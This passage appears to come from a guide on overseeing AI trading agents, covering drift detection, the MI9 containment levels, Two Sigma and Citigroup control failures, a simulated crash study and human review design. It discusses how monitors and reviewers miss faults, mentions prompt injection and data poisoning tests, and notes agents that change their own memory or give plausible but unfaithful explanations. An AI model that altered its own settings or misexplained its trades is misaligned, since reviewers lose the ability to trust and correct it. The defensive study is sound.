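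Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the evaluation's scenarios and judged the results without seeing the correct labels, while Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the governance logs. A violation that a model writes on request is probably easier to spot than one that develops over weeks of real trading. About a third of the scenarios came from finance and banking. The listed types include 149 cases of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the agent's input), 111 of data poisoning and 362 with no attack, but not gradual drift in position size. Wang and colleagues also give no separate score for the drift detector and didn't measure trading losses.

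The reported false positive rate of 0.0121% is the share of the system's detections that were false. A detector that raises 100 correct alerts and one false one has a rate of about 1% on this definition, whether it monitored ten normal days or 10,000. So a firm can't convert the figure into false alarms a year or compare it with the 11.5 above.

MI9 was also much better at detecting violations than at stopping them. It blocked about 58% of attempts and gave early warning of about 67% of violations. The blocking rate may matter more to a trading firm, because detecting a violation after an order has executed still leaves the firm with the position. Wang and colleagues accept that MI9 still needs validation in live environments.

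### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

Faults are easier to detect if the firm knows which changes to expect. That requires change control, a procedure for proposing, approving and recording changes. Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that trades with computer models, agreed in January 2025 to pay $90m in civil penalties over failures in this area. According to Newsfile's *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities*, its employees had recognised weaknesses in some models by March 2019, but the firm didn't address them until August 2023. It also failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models.

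Two Sigma repaid $165m to the affected funds and accounts. It neither admitted nor denied the SEC's charges. InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* quotes a statement in which Two Sigma said it had self-reported the issue in 2023.

The SEC sued the former Two Sigma employee in September 2025, and prosecutors announced criminal charges the same day. The claims in both cases are allegations, and the defendant was a fugitive at the time. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the employee secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they effectively copied other models' forecasts. As a result, Two Sigma allegedly traded in "amounts, concentrations, and frequencies" that differed from its intended strategies.

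In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that an employee of an investment management firm changed the models' parameters after the firm had approved and released them. When the firm discovered the scheme, the employee allegedly made more changes to hide the earlier ones. The employee received about $23m in pay for the year.

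If the allegations are true, approving the models before release gave Two Sigma little protection, because someone could still change them afterwards. A baseline for each model might not have been enough either, since a copied forecast can look reasonable on its own. Comparing the models with one another would probably have revealed more. A firm with several trading agents should compare them too, because agents that start to make the same trades may together hold one concentrated position. The alleged cover-up is a reason to keep records where neither the developer nor the agent can alter them. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend a tamper-evident log that risk staff can read without going through the business that runs the agent.

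A language-model agent can alter its own memory and instructions, so an unauthorised change may not involve a person. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which deals with the EU's AI Act, recommends saving versions of an agent's tools, memory and policy settings at regular intervals, and reassessing when drift passes a set threshold. A firm that saves only the code could miss the reason for an agent's new behaviour, because the code may not have changed.

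### Registering and testing planned changes

An entry in the change register should predict in numbers how the change will affect trading, and name the person who approved it. For the example agent, it might read: "When 20-day volatility is below 1.2%, the average position may rise to $1.6m, provided that the daily risk per position stays between $13,000 and $17,000. This entry is valid for three months." The detector then compares the agent's trading with this prediction. A $1.5m position at a volatility of 1.0% carries $15,000 of risk and passes. At a volatility of 1.5%, which is above the 1.2% limit, the same position triggers an alert.

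This lets the agent adapt without asking permission each time. It is also better than switching off the alerts while a change takes effect, which would hide any fault that began in the same week.

An approved change can introduce an unapproved one. For example, a model that fixes a bug in trading code might also alter the rule for selling. In *SysTradeBench*, Chen and Song (2026) have language models write and repair trading systems, and use test software to check whether the rules have drifted between versions. They conclude that language models are good at rapid prototyping and shallow bug fixes, but that human researchers still need to oversee critical strategies.

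The firm can run a new version in parallel with the old one before switching over. Both receive the same live data, but the new version's orders go to a simulator. Li and colleagues used a similar arrangement to study agents that could switch between two trading styles. Each agent traded in one style while a second ledger recorded what it would have done in the other. Every ten trading days, the agent decided whether to switch.

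The agents' instructions didn't reliably predict those decisions. Telling agents to be averse to losses had a clear effect in all four models tested, but telling them to favour whichever style was doing better had a statistically detectable effect in only one. A firm should therefore test how an agent applies a switching rule before relying on it.

Profits are a poor way to compare the two versions over a short period. Barton and colleagues found that the results of groups of agents with identical prompt templates differed by about $3,500. In one case, moving an agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a gain of $21 into a loss of $88. A firm can measure this ordinary variation by also running two copies of the old version. It should look first at position sizes, risk and choice of assets, because a change in the agent's choices can be visible within a day, while a difference in profit takes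 weeks to establish. A simulator also can't show how the new version's own orders would move prices.

Once the new version is trading, the old baseline no longer describes it. Wang and colleagues suggest borrowing a baseline from agents with similar objectives and using conservative thresholds until enough data has accumulated. The firm could also lower the agent's position limits during this period, when faults are hardest to recognise.

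A person should approve every reset of the baseline. If the detector resets the baseline automatically whenever behaviour settles at a new level, a fault that lasts long enough becomes part of the baseline. In the running example, the two weeks of rising positions should stay out of the baseline until the firm has explained them. Even approved resets can add up. If three in a row each accept a 20% increase in position size, positions end up 73% larger than at launch, so the firm should keep the launch baseline and show it to whoever approves the next reset.

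## Cutting exposure while a human review is pending

The alert has reached a reviewer, but the agent in the running example is still trading with $15m of gross exposure. The reviewer may need hours to find out whether volatility fell or the account value is wrong. Until then, the firm depends on an automatic response, which could range from recording more data to selling everything.

### What each response stops

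The table shows six responses applied to the example agent, assuming that the agent owns all ten shares outright and that each falls by 4.5% before the review ends.

| Automatic response | Exposure during the review | Loss from a 4.5% fall | Main harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Up to $20m | Up to $900,000 | Gives a false sense of control |
| Blocking larger positions | Up to $15m | Up to $675,000 | Rejects hedges and justified purchases |
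| Allowing only reductions | Up to $15m | Up to $675,000 | Lets a faulty agent sell at bad prices |
| Halting | $15m | $675,000 | Leaves positions with nobody managing them |
| Halting and cancelling orders | $15m | $675,000 | Also removes protective orders |
| Selling down to $1.0m per share | $10m | $450,000 | Costs money and can push prices down |

Four of the six can leave the full $15m at risk. They keep the exposure from growing, but it shrinks only when a person or an automated system sells.

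Monitoring alone doesn't prevent losses. Before the market opened on the day of Knight Capital's failure in 2012, an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying a related error. Compliance Week reports that nobody responded to them immediately. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, so staff had little reason to treat them as urgent.

The derivatives exchange Eurex can slow a trader's orders without blocking them. Eurex's *C7* (2024) describes a system with three limits. A breach of the lowest only triggers a notice, while a breach of the middle one can force a delay of 0.25 to 5 seconds between the trader's orders. A five-second delay would have held Knight's router to about 540 orders in 45 minutes, instead of millions. It would hardly affect a language-model agent that makes a decision every few minutes, so slowing orders helps mainly when software is stuck in a loop, sending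 orders repeatedly.

Blocking larger positions stops a fault from growing while the agent carries on with the rest of its work. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks in simulated 12-minute sessions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as a market maker, a trader that offers to buy and sell at the same time. A full set of order checks reduced its two-sided trading by about 15%. However, only 9 of the 89 rejected orders hit the cap on total size, while 63 broke a limit on the number of prices it could quote at once. In a separate task, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 5 percentage points less of a purchase under the size cap (uncertainty range 0.5 to 10). A size cap may therefore restrict an agent's trading less than rules about how it arranges its orders.

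A cap on gross exposure can also block a hedge. If an agent has bought $1.0m of one carmaker's shares and tries to short $1.0m of another's as protection, the second trade adds $1.0m to gross exposure. The firm can avoid this by calculating what the account would lose in a sharp market fall, with and without the new order, and allowing the order if it reduces the loss.

FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade body, describes kill switches that still accept orders that reduce risk, but an order that reduces a position doesn't always reduce risk. If an account is long $3m and short $2m, buying back the short position cuts gross exposure from $5m to $3m but raises net exposure from $1m to $3m. A rule that allows only position reductions also lets an agent sell everything because of a bad price feed. The rule suits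 an agent that seems to be buying too much, but it is a poor choice for one that may be selling in error.

Halting the agent stops both kinds of mistake but leaves its positions open. According to the SEC, Knight's loss came from the unwanted positions it still held when its router stopped, and was about 7% of their gross value. A halted agent can't respond to news or finish a hedge, so the firm has to name someone to take over its positions. The chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* in RTS 6 already requires trading firms to have alternative arrangements for this.

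Cancelling the agent's unexecuted orders prevents them from adding to the exposure. But some of those orders may be protective, such as an order to sell if the price drops. FIA treats automatic cancellation after a lost connection as optional because it can add to risk. At Eurex, a breach of the highest limit halts the trader but leaves open orders in place by default. The limit can also be set to delete all open orders. Deleted orders can't be restored, and they lose their place in the queue of orders at the same price. A firm could instead cancel only the orders that would increase exposure.

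FIA regards the kill switch as a last resort that depends on a person's judgment, and it intends its practices to cover AI as well as older trading systems. That is a good reason to automate the milder responses and leave the kill switch mostly to people. UK banks must have someone restart trading by hand after a kill switch is used, according to the PRA's *Algorithm approval process*. FIA also wants a firm's kill switch to be able to stop one trading system on its own. Otherwise, a fault in one agent could stop all of them.

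### MI9's four containment levels

MI9, by Wang and colleagues, sets out four levels of response, called graduated containment. The last column shows what each level could mean for the example agent.

| Level | What MI9 does | Effect on the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| State-preserving monitoring | Collects more data and adds human checkpoints for high-risk decisions | Keeps buying, unless the firm counts its purchases as high-risk |
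| Planning intervention | Lets the current task finish, but blocks new plans and goals until a manual review | Finishes raising its positions if that is the current task |
| Tool restriction | Withdraws some tools or replaces them with safer versions | Can't buy, and can't sell either if it loses the whole trading tool |
| Execution isolation | Moves the agent to an environment where tools give realistic but simulated responses | Sends no real orders, while someone else manages the $15m |

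A controller chooses the restriction level based on the type of violation and the agent's risk tier, and restricts agents in higher tiers more severely for the same violation. It can extend a restriction to an agent's subagents so that the agent can't avoid it by delegating to them. Wang and colleagues reserve termination for critical violations that the four levels fail to contain.

Wang and colleagues mention caps on position size as a response to drift, but none of the levels is such a cap. A cap fits best under tool restriction. The firm would replace the agent's trading tool with a version that rejects purchases above the cap but still accepts sales and hedges.

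An agent isolated in a simulated environment keeps trading there, so its memory fills up with purchases and sales that never happened. Before the agent returns to the market, the firm has to replace those records with the account's real positions. Otherwise the agent could try to sell shares it doesn't own.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the thresholds with a matrix for an investment bank:

| Agent | Monitor | Restrict | Isolate |
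|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 4, trading | Deviation of more than two standard deviations from strategy | Access to an unauthorised instrument | Position above 150% of its limit |
| Tier 3, research | Unusual pattern of data access | Proprietary information in client documents | Attempt to communicate externally |
| Tier 2, client service | Response time above five minutes | Language that violates regulations | Access to an unauthorised account |

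The matrix gives thresholds for three of the four levels and leaves out planning intervention. Its trading row applies to market hours with normal volatility, and no row covers turbulent markets, where choosing a response is hardest.

The 150% threshold is the weakest part. If a position limit is $2m, MI9 isolates the agent when the position passes $3m. A hard limit would have rejected the orders that took it past $2m. A price rise alone could have taken the position to $3m, but only if the price rose 50% after the agent reached its limit. More likely, the limit only triggered an alert and didn't block orders. A firm that copies the matrix should block orders that would take a position past 100% of its limit. If a position passes 100% for any reason other than a price rise, the block has failed, and the firm has reason to halt the agent at once.

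The matrix would also do little in the running example. The average position of $1.5m is 2.5 standard deviations above its baseline, which requires only monitoring under the matrix. Positions could then grow to $2m without any stronger response.

### Missing halts in published agents

A response that depends on the language model may come too late. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the paper that rated 15 academic trading agents, timed one popular system, TradingAgents, at more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration. Prices can fall a long way in that time, yet none of the 15 agents is described as having a halt that works without waiting for the model.

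None of the seven agents with released code enforced a position cap or a loss limit outside the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 examined each release three times for the paper, and a separate pattern search checked the code that handles orders and risk limits. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss (a rule that sells after a set loss) is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. QuantAgent's release lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. FinMem's risk-averse mode is inactive in the released code.

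These are research prototypes, and none of the releases can send an order to a broker. The missing controls become dangerous when someone connects a prototype to a real account and assumes the code does what the paper describes. Some agents outside this sample do better, including Raven, the prediction-market agent by a different Wang and colleagues. Hua and colleagues describe another, WebCryptoAgent, which separates rapid monitoring during market shocks from slower strategic analysis.

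### Freezing and selling in a simulated market

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also tested what automatic responses do when hundreds of agents hold the same share. It first measured how the language models GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. Each model received 108 market snapshots, three times each, with a position of 300 shares. The snapshots varied the recent price change, whether the position was already losing money, and whether a headline reported an investigation into the company.

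All three models usually sold all or nearly all of the position on the headline. They differed when there was no news. Luna didn't trade on price changes alone. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its position was already down 3%. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold.

The second step put simulated agents that followed these measured decisions into a market for one share, worth a constant $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds. Other traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. Three shocks tested the market:

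- a false headline about an investigation, which lowered the price by only 0.1% when there were no agents;
- a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowered it by 2.6%;
- a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, which lowered it by 9.2%, about as much as the US flash crash of May 2010.

The simulation then added two controls that act without the language model. The first, a freeze, blocks new orders for ten minutes when the price falls unusually fast, by more than three times the standard deviation of a calm minute. The second, a set of hard limits, caps each agent at 300 shares and halts any agent that has lost more than 3% of a full position. A halted agent keeps its shares.

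The table gives the average deepest price fall over 50 runs with 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's decisions.

| Controls | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

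Without controls, DeepSeek's agents nearly doubled the largest crash, from 9.2% to 17.3%. Gemini's agents deepened it to 10.8%, and Luna's made no difference because they did not respond to price changes. With the freeze and hard limits together, the fall was 9.2% for all three models. Either control alone was enough in that crash. The freeze worked better after the headline because agents sold on the news before they had lost 3%, and the hard limits could not trigger until the price was already falling.

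When the rule sold an agent's shares at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each round of sales lowered the price and pushed more agents past their own 3% thresholds, which triggered further sales. The freeze didn't help, because these sales bypassed it. Halting agents at the same threshold stopped the cascade, because a halted agent sells nothing.

US regulators suspected something similar in 2010. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* describes their preliminary findings that automated stop-loss orders and the withdrawal of electronic market makers may both have worsened the fall.

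The exchange's own safeguard, a trading pause, was too slow in the simulation. US exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price stays at the edge of a band around its average over the previous five minutes. After the false headline, the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average and the band fell along with the price. No pause began in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

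Having DeepSeek's agents decide every 60 seconds instead of every 240 didn't help either. The largest crash deepened to 35.9% because the agents sold sooner as prices fell. With the freeze and hard limits, the largest crash stayed at 9.2%.

### How far the simulation applies

The results depend on many agents making similar decisions in a thinly traded share. The 400 agents held about $12m of shares, and selling that amount over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. With twice as many value traders to absorb the selling, the agents deepened the largest crash from 4.6% to 8.6%. The false headline caused a fall of 5% or more in every run when the agents shared a trading cycle, but in 13% of runs when each agent traded on its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds. The agents still deepened the largest crash in all 15 variations.

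The measured decisions come from only nine answers for each market state. Resampling those answers gave a range of 15.8% to 18.1% for the 17.3% figure. In a further check, Luna made every agent's decisions live after the headline, and the market crashed about as often as when the agents followed the earlier measurements.

Another assumption that favours halting is that the share was always worth $100, so anyone who held on through a crash saw the price recover. In the paper's test of a permanent 8% fall in value, agents without controls pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the controls, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. Halting worked after this one sudden drop, but the test didn't cover a share that keeps losing value for weeks.

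The buyers in the simulation also never stopped buying, whereas in 2010 some traders offered worse prices and others stopped bidding altogether, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Halting an agent that mostly sells can calm a falling market, but halting a market maker removes a buyer. If many firms halt their market makers at once, the fall could deepen.

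All 400 agents had the same controls, so the experiment doesn't show what one firm would gain if it were the only one to adopt them. A single agent with $1m of a heavily traded share can sell without moving the price much. The result is a strong reason not to give a large fleet of similar agents the same selling rule, but a weaker reason to avoid selling in a single account.

### False halts in calm hours

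The freeze also stopped agents when nothing was wrong, because their own trades could move the price enough to trigger it. The number of false halts per calm hour depended on the model and on how large a fall triggered the freeze.

| Model | Threshold of three standard deviations | Threshold of five |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Luna's agents don't appear in the table because they made no trades in calm hours. Each halt lasts ten minutes, so 2.4 halts an hour would keep Gemini's agents out of the market for 24 minutes of every hour, and 0.2 an hour would keep DeepSeek's out for two. The looser threshold still worked fairly well when combined with the hard limits, keeping the deepest fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

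The position cap also reduced trading in calm hours. With both controls on, Gemini's agents traded 4.1% of their holdings per calm hour, down from 9.8%. Each agent started with 300 shares, which was also the cap, so it couldn't buy any until it had sold some. A cap of 600 shares restored trading to 9.8% and changed the deepest fall under the hard limits by at most 0.1 percentage points. An interim cap set at an agent's current holdings would also stop it from buying until it had sold something, although the firm may want that for a few hours.

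### The cost of an interim cap in the running example

Suppose the firm responds to the alert by capping each of the ten positions at $1.0m, the baseline average, and selling the excess. Suppose that the shares the agent holds gain 0.04% on a normal day, or about 10% a year, and that the firm fears a 4.5% fall.

exposure removed = 10 × ($1.5m − $1.0m) = $5m

gain forgone = $5m × 0.04% = $2,000 a day

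extra loss without the cap = $5m × 4.5% = $225,000

break-even chance = $2,000 ÷ $225,000 ≈ 0.9% a day

The cap is worth its cost if the chance of such a fall is above about 0.9% a day, or once in 112 trading days. If the shares have a daily volatility of 1.5% and all move together, a 4.5% fall is three standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a fall that large happens on about 0.13% of days, well below the 0.9% needed. Real markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, but ordinary market risk alone probably wouldn't justify the cap.

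A fault changes the calculation even when it doesn't make a fall in share prices more likely. An agent with the wrong account value may keep buying. At the $20m limit, a 4.5% fall would cost $900,000, twice the loss at the baseline exposure. If the fault has instead damaged the agent's choice of shares, the expected gain of 0.04% is doubtful, and the firm may give up nothing by capping exposure. The same is true of an agent that never had an edge, such as those in DXRG's fleets. A firm may also decide that $2,000 a day is a reasonable price for avoiding a large loss on a risk nobody chose to take.

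The break-even figure leaves out the cost of trading. If each trade costs 0.1% of its value, the firm pays $5,000 to cut the positions and another $5,000 to restore them after a false alarm. For a one-day review, the total cost rises to $12,000 and the break-even chance to about 5.3%. For a five-day review, the break-even chance is about 1.8% a day, because the firm pays the trading costs only once.

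The firm can avoid most of this cost by acting sooner. If the software had blocked further purchases when the average position reached the alert threshold of $1.4m, exposure would have stopped at about $14m and the firm would have had nothing to sell. A 4.5% fall would then have cost $630,000, compared with $450,000 under a $1.0m cap and $900,000 at the hard limit. If the agent turned out to be right about volatility, the firm would have given up the gain on $1m of shares, or about $400 a day.

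Blocking purchases at the alert threshold is a sensible default for an agent that seems to be buying too much. The reviewer can still order a sale, and will have better information than the software had about whether the positions are hedges, how easily the market can absorb them and what caused the alert.

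## Carrying out the human review

An interim cap gives a reviewer time to find out why an agent's trading has changed. Suppose the cap in the running example blocked further purchases once the average position reached $1.5m but still allowed sales and hedges. The reviewer now has to decide whether to lift the cap.

### What the reviewer needs to see

The reviewer needs all the evidence in one place, and most of it should come from sources other than the agent. This table shows a case file for the example agent, in the scenario where a data feed is at fault.

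| Item | What the file shows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Ten, averaging $1.5m against a baseline of $1.0m | Broker's records |
| Orders | Two weeks of purchases, plus any orders still waiting | Log of the order path |
| Account value | $10m in the firm's books, $15m in the agent's calculation | Both, side by side |
| Risk | $22,500 per position on a typical day, up from $15,000 | Firm's risk system |
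| Market conditions | Daily volatility of 1.5%, unchanged | A separate price feed |
| Versions | Same model and prompt as last month; no change registered | Deployment log and change register |
| Stated reasons | "Each position is 10% of the account" | Agent's log |

The reviewer needs the account value to decide this case, because the agent sized its positions using the wrong figure. With only the orders and positions, the reviewer would have seen ten ordinary holdings.

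### Five questions and four decisions

The reviewer can work through the file in this order:

1. Is the cap holding? If exposure is still growing, the reviewer stops the agent first and investigates afterwards.
2. Do the firm's records match the figures the agent used? A mismatch in positions, prices or account value points to a fault.
3. Did someone approve a change that predicts this behaviour? The reviewer checks the register, and also checks whether the model or prompt changed without an entry.
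4. Do market conditions explain the change? Larger positions make sense if volatility fell, especially if the agent reduced its positions the last time volatility rose.
5. Would the firm accept this exposure even if the explanation is sound?

The second and third questions usually have definite answers that take minutes to find. The fourth needs judgement, and the fifth concerns how much risk the firm wants to take. The answers lead to one of four decisions.

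| Decision | When it fits | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The cause is known and sound, and the exposure is acceptable | Volatility fell to 1.0%; the agent may buy again, up to $20m |
| Release with a lower limit | The cause is sound, but the firm wants less at risk | The agent may buy again, up to $16m |
| Keep the cap | The cause is still unclear | Purchases stay blocked until a set time for another look |
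| Stop | There is a fault, or exposure is still growing | The firm halts the agent, and a named trader takes over the $15m |

Before releasing a cap, the reviewer should write down the cause and the evidence for it. "Looks normal" isn't a cause, and the cap stays in place if the reviewer can't name one.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

The reason in the agent's log, that each position is 10% of the account, accurately describes the calculation. It would read the same if the account really held $15m. An explanation can't reveal a wrong input that the agent has no way to detect. A language model can also write a plausible reason that played no part in its decision.

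Giving reviewers more detail doesn't necessarily help them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. Participants missed small but important errors when the display listed the agent's steps with summaries. Designs that focused on the steps gave useful context but could also justify relying on the agent too much. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

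The order of reading may matter too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people made pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and they anchored on it. A trading reviewer should therefore answer the five questions before opening the agent's explanation, then treat the explanation as a list of claims to check. For example, the reviewer can check "10% of the account" by looking up the account's value.

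### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A 2022 order at Citigroup's London trading business showed how little a human check can achieve when the screen is badly designed. A person placed the order, not an AI agent, but the warnings that person saw had the same purpose as a review. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened.

On 2 May, a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58m of European shares as a hedge. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444bn.

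The trader did check the size, but only in one field, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The rest were soft blocks, and one button overrode them all. Only the first 18 warnings were visible without scrolling, and the trader clicked the button without scrolling down. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list, and it gave no figure because of the missing data. A second pop-up displayed the remaining total, about $196bn, and the trader clicked "OK".

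Automatic controls did most of the work:

| Stage | Value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | – | $444bn |
| Hard blocks on single orders | $248bn | $196bn |
| Orders the execution system didn't accept | $7bn | $189bn |
| Suspensions during execution | $163bn | About $25bn |

The execution algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, which also limited the damage. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk system to check a colleague's booking and saw a large, growing short position. The trader cancelled the basket at 09:10, after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4bn of shares, and it lost $48m. An index of European shares excluding the UK fell by just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

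The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA fined the firm £27.8m and the PRA fined it £33.9m, both after a 30% discount for settling.

The pop-up's weakness was already known. In August 2020, internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. That November, another trader closed a pop-up in the same system and missed a real problem. According to the PRA, the trader indicated that traders often received that warning because of data and price-limit issues.

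To avoid these mistakes, a review screen for an AI agent should show the total first, compare it with a normal day, and clearly mark missing data. It shouldn't have a button that dismisses everything at once. If a number is missing or comes from a failed feed, the cap should stay on until someone supplies the number from another source.

### Who should review

The reviewer shouldn't earn from the agent's profits, because that gives them a reason to release the agent even when the firm would be better off waiting. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer receives 5% of the profits and that lifting the cap lets the agent buy another $5m of shares. At the 0.04% daily gain assumed earlier, those shares make about $500,000 a year, of which the reviewer gets $25,000. If the shares fall by 4.5% instead, the firm loses $225,000, while the reviewer loses at most a bonus.

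Independence also matters when nobody intends harm. The PRA found that equity derivatives traders at Citigroup had changed a size limit in their price-quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval from a risk council, because they didn't know they needed it. At least 31 of the changes raised the limit.

Reviewers also need to withstand pressure from the trading desk to restart its agent. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), people acting as investment advisers endorsed fraudulent high-risk investments in 13% to 14% of cases. When the investor kept pressing, these advisers dropped their warnings far more often than AI models did. A head of trading who keeps calling could have a similar effect on a junior reviewer.

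Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends assigning oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. For a trading firm, that suggests choosing someone in the risk function who understands the strategy and can stop the agent without asking the trading desk. The desk can supply facts, such as why it changed a prompt, but it shouldn't make the decision.

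### If nobody answers

The cap should never expire just because a reviewer is busy. If the software lifts it after an hour without a reviewer's response, the agent can trade at full size again just when the firm is least able to respond. Keeping purchases blocked overnight costs comparatively little, between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars a day in the running example.

The case still has to reach someone. At 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, the Citigroup desk that monitored internal orders handed over to another desk because of planned leave. The covering desk normally dealt with outside clients and escalated none of the 284 alerts about oversized orders. A second team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

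A firm can require the reviewer to accept each case within, say, 15 minutes. If the reviewer doesn't, the software sends the case to a named deputy who has been trained on the same agents. If the deputy doesn't accept it either, the software should block all new positions, including those the interim cap still allowed, and keep calling people. The deadline should apply only to accepting the case, because a deadline for deciding it would encourage a quick release.

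### What experiments show about human checking

Recent experiments suggest that people may miss faults even when the firm has asked them to check. None involved a trading agent, so their percentages don't apply directly here.

In the study closest to finance, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased, so human oversight didn't filter out the discriminatory advice. Bias can be hard to spot in a single loan application, but a trading reviewer can compare a $15m position with a $10m limit.

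Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined faults that give no obvious sign. They asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 such defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed a defect.

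Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although those groups had only seven and six people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A firm should therefore choose reviewers for their knowledge of trading and risk rather than for how often they use AI.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This suggests that a firm should be wary of very quick approvals, though it doesn't prove that slower checking finds more faults, because some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

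Direct tests of time pressure have had mixed results. Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes confidently wrong. A 30-second limit cut the share of correct answers from 52% to 39%, but it didn't reliably change how often people followed faulty advice. With or without the limit, they followed it on more than 70% of the puzzles where they consulted the assistant. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical specialists examining tissue images, found that time pressure made the specialists rely more on AI advice. Wrong advice didn't mislead them more often, but it had worse effects when it did.

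Shaw and Nave also found that people rejected faulty advice more often, 42% of the time instead of 20%, when they were paid for correct answers and told immediately whether each answer was right. Even then, they followed most of the faulty advice. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

Reviewers may also become less careful with repetition. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period. The study had no direct measure of code quality, so better AI code could explain part of the rise. But the median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5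 hours, which would fit a growing backlog.

### How many reviews a firm should expect

At 11.5 false alarms per agent a year, the rate calculated earlier for a threshold of two standard deviations, a firm with 40 agents has:

40 × 11.5 = 460 reviews a year

460 ÷ 252 trading days ≈ 1.8 reviews a day

That is before any real fault. If each review takes two hours, false alarms use up nearly half of one person's working day.

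The load grows quickly when the firm monitors more measures, such as position size, risk, order rate and choice of assets. Suppose each measure has a 4.55% chance of a false alarm on any day, the measures are independent, and the firm combines all of an agent's alarms from one day into a single review. With *m* measures, the expected number of reviews is:

reviews per day = 40 × (1 − 0.9545^*m*)

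| Measures per agent | Reviews per day | Reviews per year | Hours per day at two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 460 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 900 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 2,090 | 16.6 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 3,750 | 29.8 |

With ten measures, false alarms alone would keep nearly four people busy. There would be fewer reviews if the measures tend to move together. But alarms also cluster, because all the agents react to the same market. On a turbulent day, half the agents might need a review at once, so a firm that hires for the average day will have a queue when delay is most dangerous.

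A reviewer of these cases would rarely see a real fault. If the 40 agents have five real faults a year between them and the firm uses one measure, about 99% of reviews would turn up nothing wrong. Patrick Hall of George Washington University says in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that someone who checks the same thing every day and finds nothing wrong will tune out.

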